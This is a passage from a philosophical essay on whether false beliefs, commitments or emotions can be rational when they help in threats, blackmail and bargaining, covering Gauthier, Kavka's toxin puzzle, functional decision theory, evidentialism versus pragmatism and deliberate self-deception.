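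Gauthier thinks it can be rational to carry out a threat that belongs to a wider policy. Suppose a firm answers every price cut with a price war, and has earned 90 by discouraging competitors this way. If one of them cuts prices anyway and a price war would cost 30, the firm should fight, because it will still be 60 better off than without the policy. It shouldn't fight if the war would cost 200, which is more than the policy has earned. Gauthier therefore thinks that a rational person can't sincerely make an "apocalyptic threat", one that would bring disaster on her if it failed, so Kavka's nation may be unable to protect itself with such a threat.

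Parfit attacks a similar test that Gauthier proposed elsewhere. He imagines two men on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb that would kill them both, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and this once saves his life. Then, just after a rescue party lands on the beach, the first man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. By Gauthier's test, the second man should refuse and die, because he has gained more from his disposition than he is about to lose. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to refuse.

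Both men on the island have accurate beliefs about the bomb, but the dispute raises a problem for replacing false beliefs with commitments. Gauthier claimed that nobody could intend to retaliate while believing that retaliating would be irrational. If he is right, and Parfit is right that retaliating would be irrational, then a person can form the intention only by holding a false belief about what is rational.

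Parfit accepts that a false belief about rationality might be useful. But people can sometimes acquire a disposition to act in ways they think irrational, as the owner of the safe did, though this may take drugs or hypnosis. Someone who did need the false belief could still have accurate beliefs about the bomb, the war and her enemy.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raised the problem of forming such an intention. An eccentric billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She "need not drink the toxin to receive the money" (Kavka, quoted in Somers, *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, 2010). If she forms the intention, the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink.

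By then she will have no reason to drink, and she can see this in advance. According to *On the Rationalist* (2009), Kavka concluded that she can't form the intention and so can't win the money. Gauthier thinks she can form it, and that she should then drink the toxin. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin", since she is better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than if she had never formed the intention.

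If she falsely believed that the billionaire paid only people who drank the toxin, she would have no trouble intending to drink it. But Gauthier describes a commitment that might work just as well. Shortly before midnight, someone ties her to a couch and puts a tube in her mouth, with a timer that will release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepts this as proof of her intention, she wins the money without holding a false belief. She is ill for a day in either case, but the commitment also requires her to spend the night tied to a couch.

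### Anger, guilt and pride

The economist Robert Frank thinks that emotions can serve the same purpose as the couch. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012) explains that, in Frank's view, guilt restrains people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so isn't in their interest.

People with strong feelings needn't be wrong about the facts. The New York Review of Books, discussing Frank's book during the years of apartheid, gives the example of a shopper who won't buy a South African melon. The shopper may be convinced that a boycott won't help end apartheid and still not want a melon produced under such unjust conditions.

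Pride could protect the woman with the letters in the same way. Suppose she knows that publication would harm her as much as losing 100, but giving in would be so humiliating that paying 40 would feel as bad as losing 110. She will refuse to pay, and if the blackmailer can see this, he will leave her alone. She also keeps the letters locked up, because she knows how harmful they are. Her pride therefore benefits her as long as he misreads her less than 40% of the time. For the false belief, which leads her to leave the drawer unlocked, the limit is 25%.

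But a desire that produces the right response can still do more harm than the error it replaces. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts that Frank's book begins with a feud in which some of the Hatfields massacred some of the McCoys and brought revenge on themselves. If the woman's pride also led her into quarrels that cost her 20, she would have done better with the false belief and the unlocked drawer.

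### Whether to refuse a blackmailer

A woman without pride could still refuse on principle, though philosophers disagree about whether she should. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer with a secret whose release would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. She has written a program that will publish the secret unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

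According to *causal decision theory*, one should choose the act with the best expected consequences. Once the program is running, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so a victim who follows this theory will pay. The blackmailer runs the program because she can predict this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such a victim would gladly have paid beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse.

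Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, which tells a person to ask what would happen if her way of making decisions led to one choice or another. If it led her to pay, the blackmailer would have predicted this and threatened her, whereas if it led her to refuse, she would probably never have received a threat. So she should refuse, even when she already has the blackmailer's letter. They deny that she is deluded about cause and effect, because she knows that the blackmailer's program is running and what it will do.

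The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks this advice is insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain he will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz says this person should of course pay. Being someone who refuses might have prevented the threat, but now that he has received it, "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

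Both sides allow for blackmailers who sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a blackmailer threatens everyone he expects to pay and nobody else, and his predictions are right with probability r, whether the person would pay or refuse. Let D be the demand and H the harm he does to anyone who refuses.

1. He threatens a woman who would pay with probability r, so she loses rD on average.
2. He threatens a woman who would refuse only by mistake, so she loses (1 − r)H on average.
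3. Refusing is the better policy only if (1 − r)H < rD, or in other words if r > H/(H + D).

With a harm of 100 and a demand of 40, a woman who would refuse does better than one who would pay only if r is above 100/140, or about 0.71. If the blackmailer is right 80% of the time, the woman who would refuse loses 20 on average and the one who would pay loses 32. If he is right only 60% of the time, the first loses 40 and the second 24. The woman who thought her letters were harmless could tolerate more mistakes, up to 40%, because her blackmailer never overlooked anybody who would have paid.

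The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example also threatens everyone who would pay, so they always lose $1,000. A victim who would refuse does better only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens her less than 0.1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should refuse if the chance of a mistake is 0.09%, because she then loses $900 on average. They also say she should pay if the chance is 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost her only $110 on average.

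Schwarz assumes that his blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. The blackmailer demands only $1, so if ruin means losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if he wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If he is less accurate than that, Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with Schwarz that one should pay.

When the blackmailer is that accurate, they disagree about whom to compare. Those who pay do better among people who have already received a threat, but those who would refuse do better among everyone he might have threatened. Schwarz grants that the second comparison makes sense, but he thinks a different desire would give the same protection. If the victim is vengeful and would rather see both of them ruined than submit, causal decision theory tells him to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone.

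A vengeful man's refusal doesn't show what someone who cares only about his own losses should do when he is blackmailed, because the two face different choices. But neither Schwarz nor Yudkowsky and Soares think the victim needs a false belief. Schwarz's victim refuses out of spite and theirs refuses on principle, and both know what they will lose if the blackmailer has misjudged them.

### When the other person wants the facts

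The robber and the blackmailers want to know what their victims will do, whereas a customer looking at a used car wants to know about the car. Suppose the customer can tell from the dealer's face anything she knows for certain about the gearbox. As before, he will pay 5,000 if he thinks the gearbox is sound and 3,000 if he thinks it is failing.

If the dealer knows the gearbox is failing, the customer can see this in her face and will offer 3,000. If she swore never to take less than 5,000, or were too proud to haggle, he would leave. The house seller could replace her false belief about her debt with a contract, because her buyer cared about the lowest price she would accept. The dealer's customer cares about the gearbox, and nothing she resolves to do will hide what she knows about it.

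She could persuade him to pay 5,000 by offering a warranty, because he would then have no reason to care what she knows. But if the repair costs 2,000, she will be left with 3,000.

She would get more for the car if she didn't know that the gearbox was failing. Suppose half of all such cars have failing gearboxes, and the customer can see that she has never had hers examined. He will offer 4,000, the average of the two prices, so she gains 1,000 from her ignorance without believing anything false. If she sincerely believed that the gearbox was sound, and he trusted her confidence, she would gain 2,000. To get that much with accurate beliefs, she would have to mislead him in some other way, which is difficult because her face shows what she believes.

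If nobody yet knows the state of the gearbox, having it examined gives her an even chance of getting 5,000 or 3,000. That averages 4,000, the same as she gets by staying ignorant, so ignorance protects her from risk but doesn't raise her expected price. She gains on average only if she already has reason to suspect a fault that her customers don't suspect.

### Why deliberate ignorance looks bad

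Customers can work this out too, so they may wonder why a dealer hasn't looked. Suppose five dealers have gearboxes that make different noises. From the noises, they form well-calibrated credences of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% that their gearboxes are sound. Examining a gearbox is free, and customers can see what a dealer has learned from doing so, but they can't detect what she suspected beforehand.

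1. If nobody looks, customers offer 4,000 for every car. The dealer with a credence of 90% expects 4,800 if she looks, so she does.
2. The other four gearboxes have an average chance of 40% of being sound, so customers now offer only 3,800 for an unexamined car. The dealer with a credence of 70% expects 4,400 if she looks, so she looks too.
3. The offer falls to 3,600, and the dealer with a credence of 50% looks because she expects 4,000. It then falls to 3,400, and the dealer with a credence of 30% looks because she expects 3,600.
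4. Only the dealer with a credence of 10% is left. Customers offer her 3,200, exactly what she would expect to get by looking.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. The last dealer gains nothing by staying ignorant, because customers have correctly taken her ignorance as bad news.

Unravelling may stop early if examinations are expensive. If one costs 500, the dealers with credences of 90% and 70% still have their gearboxes examined, because they expect to gain more than that from higher prices. The next dealer would gain only 400, so she and the other two stay ignorant and get 3,600 each. Customers will also be less suspicious if many sellers have an innocent reason for not knowing, such as having just inherited a car they can't examine before the sale.

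A dealer who falsely believes that her gearbox is sound avoids this suspicion, because she looks just like someone who has had it examined and found it sound. But if every dealer with a failing gearbox convinced herself that it was sound, customers could learn nothing from a dealer's confidence, and they would offer 4,000 for every car. Dealers with sound gearboxes would then want to prove it with a mechanic's report, and customers would start to wonder about anyone without one. A dealer who believed that her failing gearbox was sound would have no reason to refuse an inspection, which would correct her belief and lose her the extra 1,000.

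## Whether a useful false belief is rational, and whether anyone can choose it

Suppose the house seller has no discreet agent, contract or second buyer to help her. She owes the bank $200,000, and the buyer can see in her face what she thinks she owes. She would gain $25,000 on average if she believed she owed $250,000. A chemist offers her a pill that will make her believe this until the sale is over and forget that she took it. She will still remember the bank's letters, which all give the debt as $200,000, but she will feel sure they are wrong. Her belief will go against her evidence.

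If the pill is cheap and has no other effects, she has a good reason to take it. Philosophers can agree on this, but they disagree about whether the belief will be rational once she has it.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to take the pill

*Evidentialists* hold that only evidence can be a reason to believe something. On their view, the $25,000 is a reason for the seller to take the pill, but not to think that she owes $250,000. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit distinguishes *object-given* reasons, which come from facts about what one believes, from *state-given* reasons, which would come from the benefits of believing it. A letter from the bank gives the seller an object-given reason to believe that she owes $200,000. Parfit thinks that supposed state-given reasons are better described as reasons to want a belief and bring it about.

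Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, argues that a belief is rational only because of the considerations it rests on, and that it can't rest on its own usefulness. One can tell what a belief rests on by asking what would make the person give it up. Suppose a man hears a rumour that Smith has won the lottery and drives over to ask him for money. He finds Smith in a mansion and realises that Smith has been rich for years. The rumour led the man to believe that Smith is rich, but his belief doesn't rest on it, because he won't change his mind when Smith tells him the rumour was false.

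The money plays the same part in the seller's belief as the rumour does in this one. Suppose the buyer announces that he will pay exactly $220,000 or nothing. If she hears this before taking the pill, she won't take it, because she would lose the sale. If she hears it an hour afterwards, she will still believe that she owes $250,000 and turn him down. So the money was her reason for taking the pill, but not for believing that she owes $250,000.

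Kelly accepts that it can be rational to make oneself hold an irrational belief, just as the owner of the safe in Parfit's robbery could rationally make himself act irrationally. He also thinks the point applies to other attitudes, such as fear. If a dangerous animal is more likely to attack people who fear it, a man who meets one would be safer without his fear. This gives him a reason to calm himself, but his fear is still appropriate because the animal is dangerous.

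Kelly isn't sure why beliefs can't be based on their benefits, but he suggests that this is part of what makes a state a belief. He also says his argument only shifts the burden of proof to opponents of evidentialism, and doesn't prove evidentialism. Those opponents can reply that he has shown only which reasons people are able to respond to, and that there may be other reasons for belief.

### Benefits as reasons to believe

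*Pragmatists* hold that the benefits of a belief can be reasons to believe it. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, argues that some recent evidentialists demand too much of a reason. Their conditions would also rule out practical reasons for action, she says, although both sides accept that such reasons exist. For example, if a reason had to be able to produce a response directly, as evidence produces belief, a child's interests couldn't be a parent's reason for sending her to a good university. The parent can't do that just by deciding to, and may have to save money and help with schoolwork for years, but the child's interests are still her reason for doing it. Kelly, who gives this example, agrees that directness can't be the test.

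Rinard also defends a principle she calls Equal Treatment, which holds that the same things determine the rationality of every state. If the seller should judge a loan or a contract by its expected benefits, she should judge a belief that way too. Believing that she owes $250,000 is then rational, because it will earn her $25,000 and do no harm. The bank's letters matter only to the extent that believing them would benefit her. It also seems to follow that her accurate belief is irrational when she has the pill in front of her.

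Singh's *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief* denies that evidentialists treat belief as a special case. Kelly's example of the frightened man supports this reply. If usefulness doesn't make fear or regret appropriate, evidentialists can judge belief as they judge other attitudes, and judge actions differently.

Pragmatism also has an awkward consequence for the seller. Once she has taken the pill, she can't cite the $25,000 as her reason for believing that she owes $250,000, because that would show her the belief is false. A pragmatist can answer that a reason may exist even if nobody can use it when working out what to believe. But the seller can use the same $25,000 as a reason for taking the pill, which is what an evidentialist would expect.

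A weaker view wouldn't help the seller. Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, distinguishes pragmatism about reasons from *pragmatic encroachment*, another account of how practical matters can affect what people ought to believe. On a common version of encroachment, practical matters affect how much evidence a belief needs. Someone who will have to sleep in the station if she misses the last train may need better evidence of its time than someone who lives nearby. But all the seller's evidence indicates that she owes $200,000, so no standard of evidence, however low, would justify her in believing that she owes $250,000.

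### Two standards for one belief

Foley judges rationality relative to goals and accepts that a belief can be rational given everything a person wants, even if it isn't epistemically rational. His view is therefore a form of *pluralism*, which allows more than one standard of rational belief. The seller's belief is irrational given the goal of accuracy but rational given the goal of making money.

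According to a review of Foley's book *Working Without a Net*, one also has to choose a point of view from which to judge a belief, such as that of an expert, a well-informed observer or the believer herself after deep reflection. An observer who knows about the seller's debt and her buyer can see that her belief is false and profitable. The seller also thinks it is profitable, but only because she thinks it will stop her from accepting an offer too low to pay off her debt.

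If she asks what she ought to believe without naming a goal, a pluralist may say her question is incomplete. If she weighed all her goals together, the money would probably outweigh accuracy unless she cared a great deal about being right. But that judgment would still be relative to her goals, and it wouldn't show that the accuracy standard was mistaken or that her belief met it.

Kelly objects to making epistemic rationality depend on goals in this way. The philosopher Adam Leite tried to answer him by separating what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. Kelly replied that someone could then sensibly say that she had overwhelming evidence for something but no reason to think it was true, which sounds absurd. Brössel and colleagues think it sounds absurd only because we normally assume that people want the truth about whatever they are discussing. They would call the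 seller's belief epistemically irrational, but rational "de facto" if it serves the goals she really has.

In *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality*, Bondy (2012) rejects goal-based accounts of epistemic rationality but accepts that a belief can be practically rational and epistemically irrational. In one of his examples, Alexei has good evidence that his wife is unfaithful, but he desperately wants to save his marriage. If he stops believing that she is faithful, he will be unable to hide his coldness, and the marriage will end. So when she asks him to trust her, he believes her.

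### When a false belief makes someone more accurate

The seller gives up accuracy for money, but a false belief can sometimes make a person's beliefs more accurate overall. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, discuss a puzzle that the philosopher Hilary Greaves published in 2013. Emily is in a garden with a child playing in front of her and ten more children in a summerhouse. The ten can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, as she should be, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that the first child isn't there, all ten will come out.

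One way to measure inaccuracy is to take the difference between each credence and the truth, counting a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0, then square the differences and add them up.

1. If Emily believes her eyes, she is exactly right about the first child. Her credence in each of the others coming out should be 0.5, so each adds 0.25 whatever happens. Her total inaccuracy is 2.5.
2. If she denies that the first child is there, that belief adds 1. She can then be certain that the other ten will come out, and she will be right. Her total inaccuracy is 1.

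Foley's epistemic goal rules out the physics student's inflated opinion of her talent, because she would learn the resulting truths only years later. It doesn't obviously rule out Emily's bargain, because she holds all eleven credences at the same moment.

Yet it seems plainly irrational for her to deny that there is a child in front of her. Greaves takes this as a serious problem for anyone who explains epistemic rationality as the pursuit of accuracy. Konek and Levinstein think that such an explanation can survive if one judges a state of mind differently from the act of getting into it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her notes.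 An act is good if it makes the world more as one wants it to be, while a belief is good if it matches the world as it is.

If Emily accepts the bargain, the first child is still in front of her and the other ten are sure to come out. She can work out that someone certain of all eleven facts would be more accurate than she is. Konek and Levinstein call her epistemically irrational because, by her own best estimate, a different set of beliefs fits the world better. Trying to adopt those beliefs would make the ten children less likely to come out and leave her less accurate. That is a reason not to switch, but it doesn't make her present beliefs fit the world any better.

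This reply requires Emily to keep a set of beliefs that she knows will be less accurate overall than another set she could have adopted. Konek and Levinstein compare her to a man choosing a present for his wife. He could guarantee that she got what she wanted by buying her socks and giving her a pill that made her want socks. He would be a better giver of presents if he found out what she already wanted, even if he sometimes got it wrong. The comparison explains why it matters how a belief comes to match the world. It won't persuade someone who cares only about the final accuracy score, but that person is choosing an act by its results, as the seller does.

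In another of Greaves's cases, Alice's boss is insecure and more likely to promote her if she seems unconfident. She can't fake this, so if her credence that he will promote her is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Her credence matches her chance only if it is one half. If the promotion is worth $20,000 to her, that accurate credence gives her an expected $10,000, but she would get the full $20,000 if she were sure he wouldn't promote her.

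Now suppose the boss will certainly promote her if her credence that she'll be promoted is below one half, and certainly won't otherwise. Whatever credence she has, she can see that a very different one would be more accurate, but if she adopted that one, his decision would make it inaccurate too. Konek and Levinstein accept that she can't be epistemically rational here, but they attribute this to her situation rather than to a flaw in the standard.

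### An act and a state of mind

Before the seller takes the pill, she correctly believes that she owes $200,000 and that she would profit from believing otherwise, so she doesn't have to choose between two beliefs about her debt. The two standards don't contradict each other either, because taking the pill can be instrumentally rational even though the belief it gives her is epistemically irrational. The conflict is between the act and the belief it produces, since she can't take the pill and also keep a belief that fits her evidence.

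Pluralists may prefer to say that two standards apply to the same belief, and we can assess her belief by what it earns. But that assessment can only guide what she does. Before the sale, she has to decide whether to take the pill. If she later discovered what she had done, she would have to decide whether to take another to restore the belief. The $25,000 wouldn't help her find out what she owes at either point.

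Whether she should take the pill also depends on how much she values accuracy. If she would give up more than $25,000 to avoid being deceived about her own affairs for a month, she should refuse the pill even though it would make her richer.

### Deciding to believe

Real sellers have no such pill, and the philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that nobody can get the same result by deciding to. Believing something means taking it to be true. If the seller could acquire beliefs at will, she would know that she could acquire them whether or not they were true. She couldn't then regard a belief she knew she had acquired this way as her view of how things are. The argument doesn't apply to the pill, because she forgets taking it.

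People can choose to treat something as true while they decide what to do. Bondy calls this *acceptance* and distinguishes it from belief, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his work. The seller could accept during the negotiation that she owes $250,000, but the buyer would see in her face that she didn't believe it.

Sometimes a person can get a belief by making it true. Kelly takes an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, who imagines being offered money to believe that the lights in his office are on. He can earn the money by switching them on. The seller could do something similar by borrowing another $50,000 against the house, if anyone would lend it to her. She would then be right that she owed $250,000. If the lender could claim only the house, she would also be right to refuse $220,000.

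A person can also choose which questions to investigate. Kelly points out that someone could look further only into matters where the evidence was unwelcome, and her beliefs would still fit her evidence at every moment. This can make her confident, but it can't make people who do it more confident on average than the facts warrant. Suppose a dealer's credence that her gearbox is sound is 0.4, and she consults one mechanic after another until her credence either reaches 0.8 or falls to zero. If she draws the right conclusion from each report, she has only a 50% chance of reaching 0.8, because her credence must still average 0.4. Of the dealers who reach 0.8, 80% will have sound gearboxes.

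It wouldn't help the house seller, because she is unlikely to find a letter that says $250,000, however long she searches. Pascal imagined a listener in her position, who accepts that believing in God would benefit him but finds that he can't believe. Pascal tells him to take part in religious rituals and copy believers in everything until he becomes one. Alston adds other methods, such as attending only to favourable evidence, avoiding people who disagree, and hypnosis. Kelly says that only experience can show how well these methods work. The debaters who had to defend a randomly assigned side shifted their estimates by only a few percentage points, and that was on questions whose answers they didn't know. The seller would have to convince herself that a figure she had read many times was wrong by $50,000.

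### Choosing a bias without knowing the truth

Yudkowsky thinks there is a deeper problem than willpower. His essay *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* considers the idea that a wise person would decide when to be rational and pick whichever biases would make her happiest. His argument against it goes as follows:

1. To choose a bias well, she has to know what will happen if she has it and what will happen if she doesn't.
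2. To know that, she needs an accurate view of the very matter she wants to be wrong about.
3. Once she has that view, she can't get rid of it, because she would have to forget it and then forget that she had forgotten.
4. If she chooses without it, she is taking a risk of unknown size.

He gives the example of a driver who enjoys overrating her skill and doesn't bother with a seat belt. To tell whether the pleasure is worth the danger, she has to know how well she really drives, and once she knows that, she no longer overrates herself.

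The second step is too strong for some cases. The seller gains on average from believing that she owes any amount between $200,000 and $300,000, so she needs only a rough idea of what the house might be worth to the buyer. If she overshoots, she loses the house, but accurate beliefs would also have left her with nothing. The driver has to be more careful, because she may die if she misjudges the danger.

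There is also some evidence against the third step. In *A Dialogue on Doublethink*, a blogger named Brienne describes how she stopped being late. When she saw a deadline, she would move it earlier in her mind and then forget the real time, so a 2:30 flight became a 2:00 flight. She did this for about three months before she noticed the pattern. She was then afraid of walking out of a meeting before it was due to begin, so for important appointments she scheduled messages to remind herself that she still had ten minutes. This is one person's account of her own memory, but it suggests that someone can hide a fact from herself without first consciously planning to.

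### Leaving the choice to someone else

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the same person chooses the error and believes it. The house seller could avoid the problem when she had a talkative agent to mislead. She picked the figure, and he believed it without having to forget anything. His belief was also epistemically rational, since owners usually know what they owe.

However, whoever chooses the belief may have different interests from the person who holds it. An owner who lies to her agent keeps the extra money. A sect that teaches a girl that its founder never slept may gain a loyal member while she loses opportunities outside it. Even a parent who raises a child to be overconfident for the child's own good has to guess what sort of life the child will lead.

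People can hold useful false beliefs without choosing them. A commenter on *In Defence of False Beliefs* suggests that evolution may have given people biases that usually helped them socially, especially in the distant past. The optimistic lawyers in Bar-Gill's model didn't choose their outlook either, and in neither case did anyone have to know the truth first and then forget it.

But the traits that selection spreads don't always benefit the people who have them. Delusion spread among the firms in the Cournot game even though it left them all worse off. A bias that evolved because it helped people have more children might make them miserable, and one that suited small groups might be ruinous in a stock market. Someone who inherits a bias therefore can't assume that it is good for her, and if she investigates whether it is, she may lose the bias.

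She might instead copy the beliefs of successful people without asking whether they are true. Another commenter objects that successful people hold many absurd beliefs, and that it is hard to tell whether they succeeded because of those beliefs or in spite of them. It is usually easier to check whether a belief makes good predictions.

### How one error leads to others

Brienne eventually stopped deceiving herself about deadlines, although she thought doing so had improved her life and she is now sometimes late. She had come to believe she couldn't confine the habit to the cases she had chosen. If a person sometimes benefits from ignoring a sign that something is wrong, she has to pause whenever she notices one and consider whether to look into it. Brienne thinks many signs escape attention during that pause.

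Her boyfriend had told her for months that she seemed to resent his requests, and she had sincerely denied it. Soon after she gave up self-deception, she noticed the resentment. She reports that she also began to notice and act on her own confusion several times a day, up from a couple of times a week. She may have been paying closer attention because she had just resolved to, so her experience doesn't prove that the deadlines caused the other errors. One reader doubted that accuracy was what most people lacked, since he knew people who reasoned better than he did but couldn't make themselves act. Another pointed out that a person who is right when everyone around her is wrong may be in immediate danger, whatever accuracy would do for her in the long run.

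Errors can also spread because beliefs have to fit together. The seller remembers the bank's letters, so she can keep believing that she owes $250,000 only if she thinks the bank has made a mistake. If the bank can get her debt wrong by $50,000, she has less reason to trust anything else it tells her. Suppose that if she takes the pill, there is a one-in-four chance that the bank will warn her about a fraud that would cost her $100,000 and she will ignore the warning. Her expected loss is then $25,000, and she has gained nothing overall by taking the pill.
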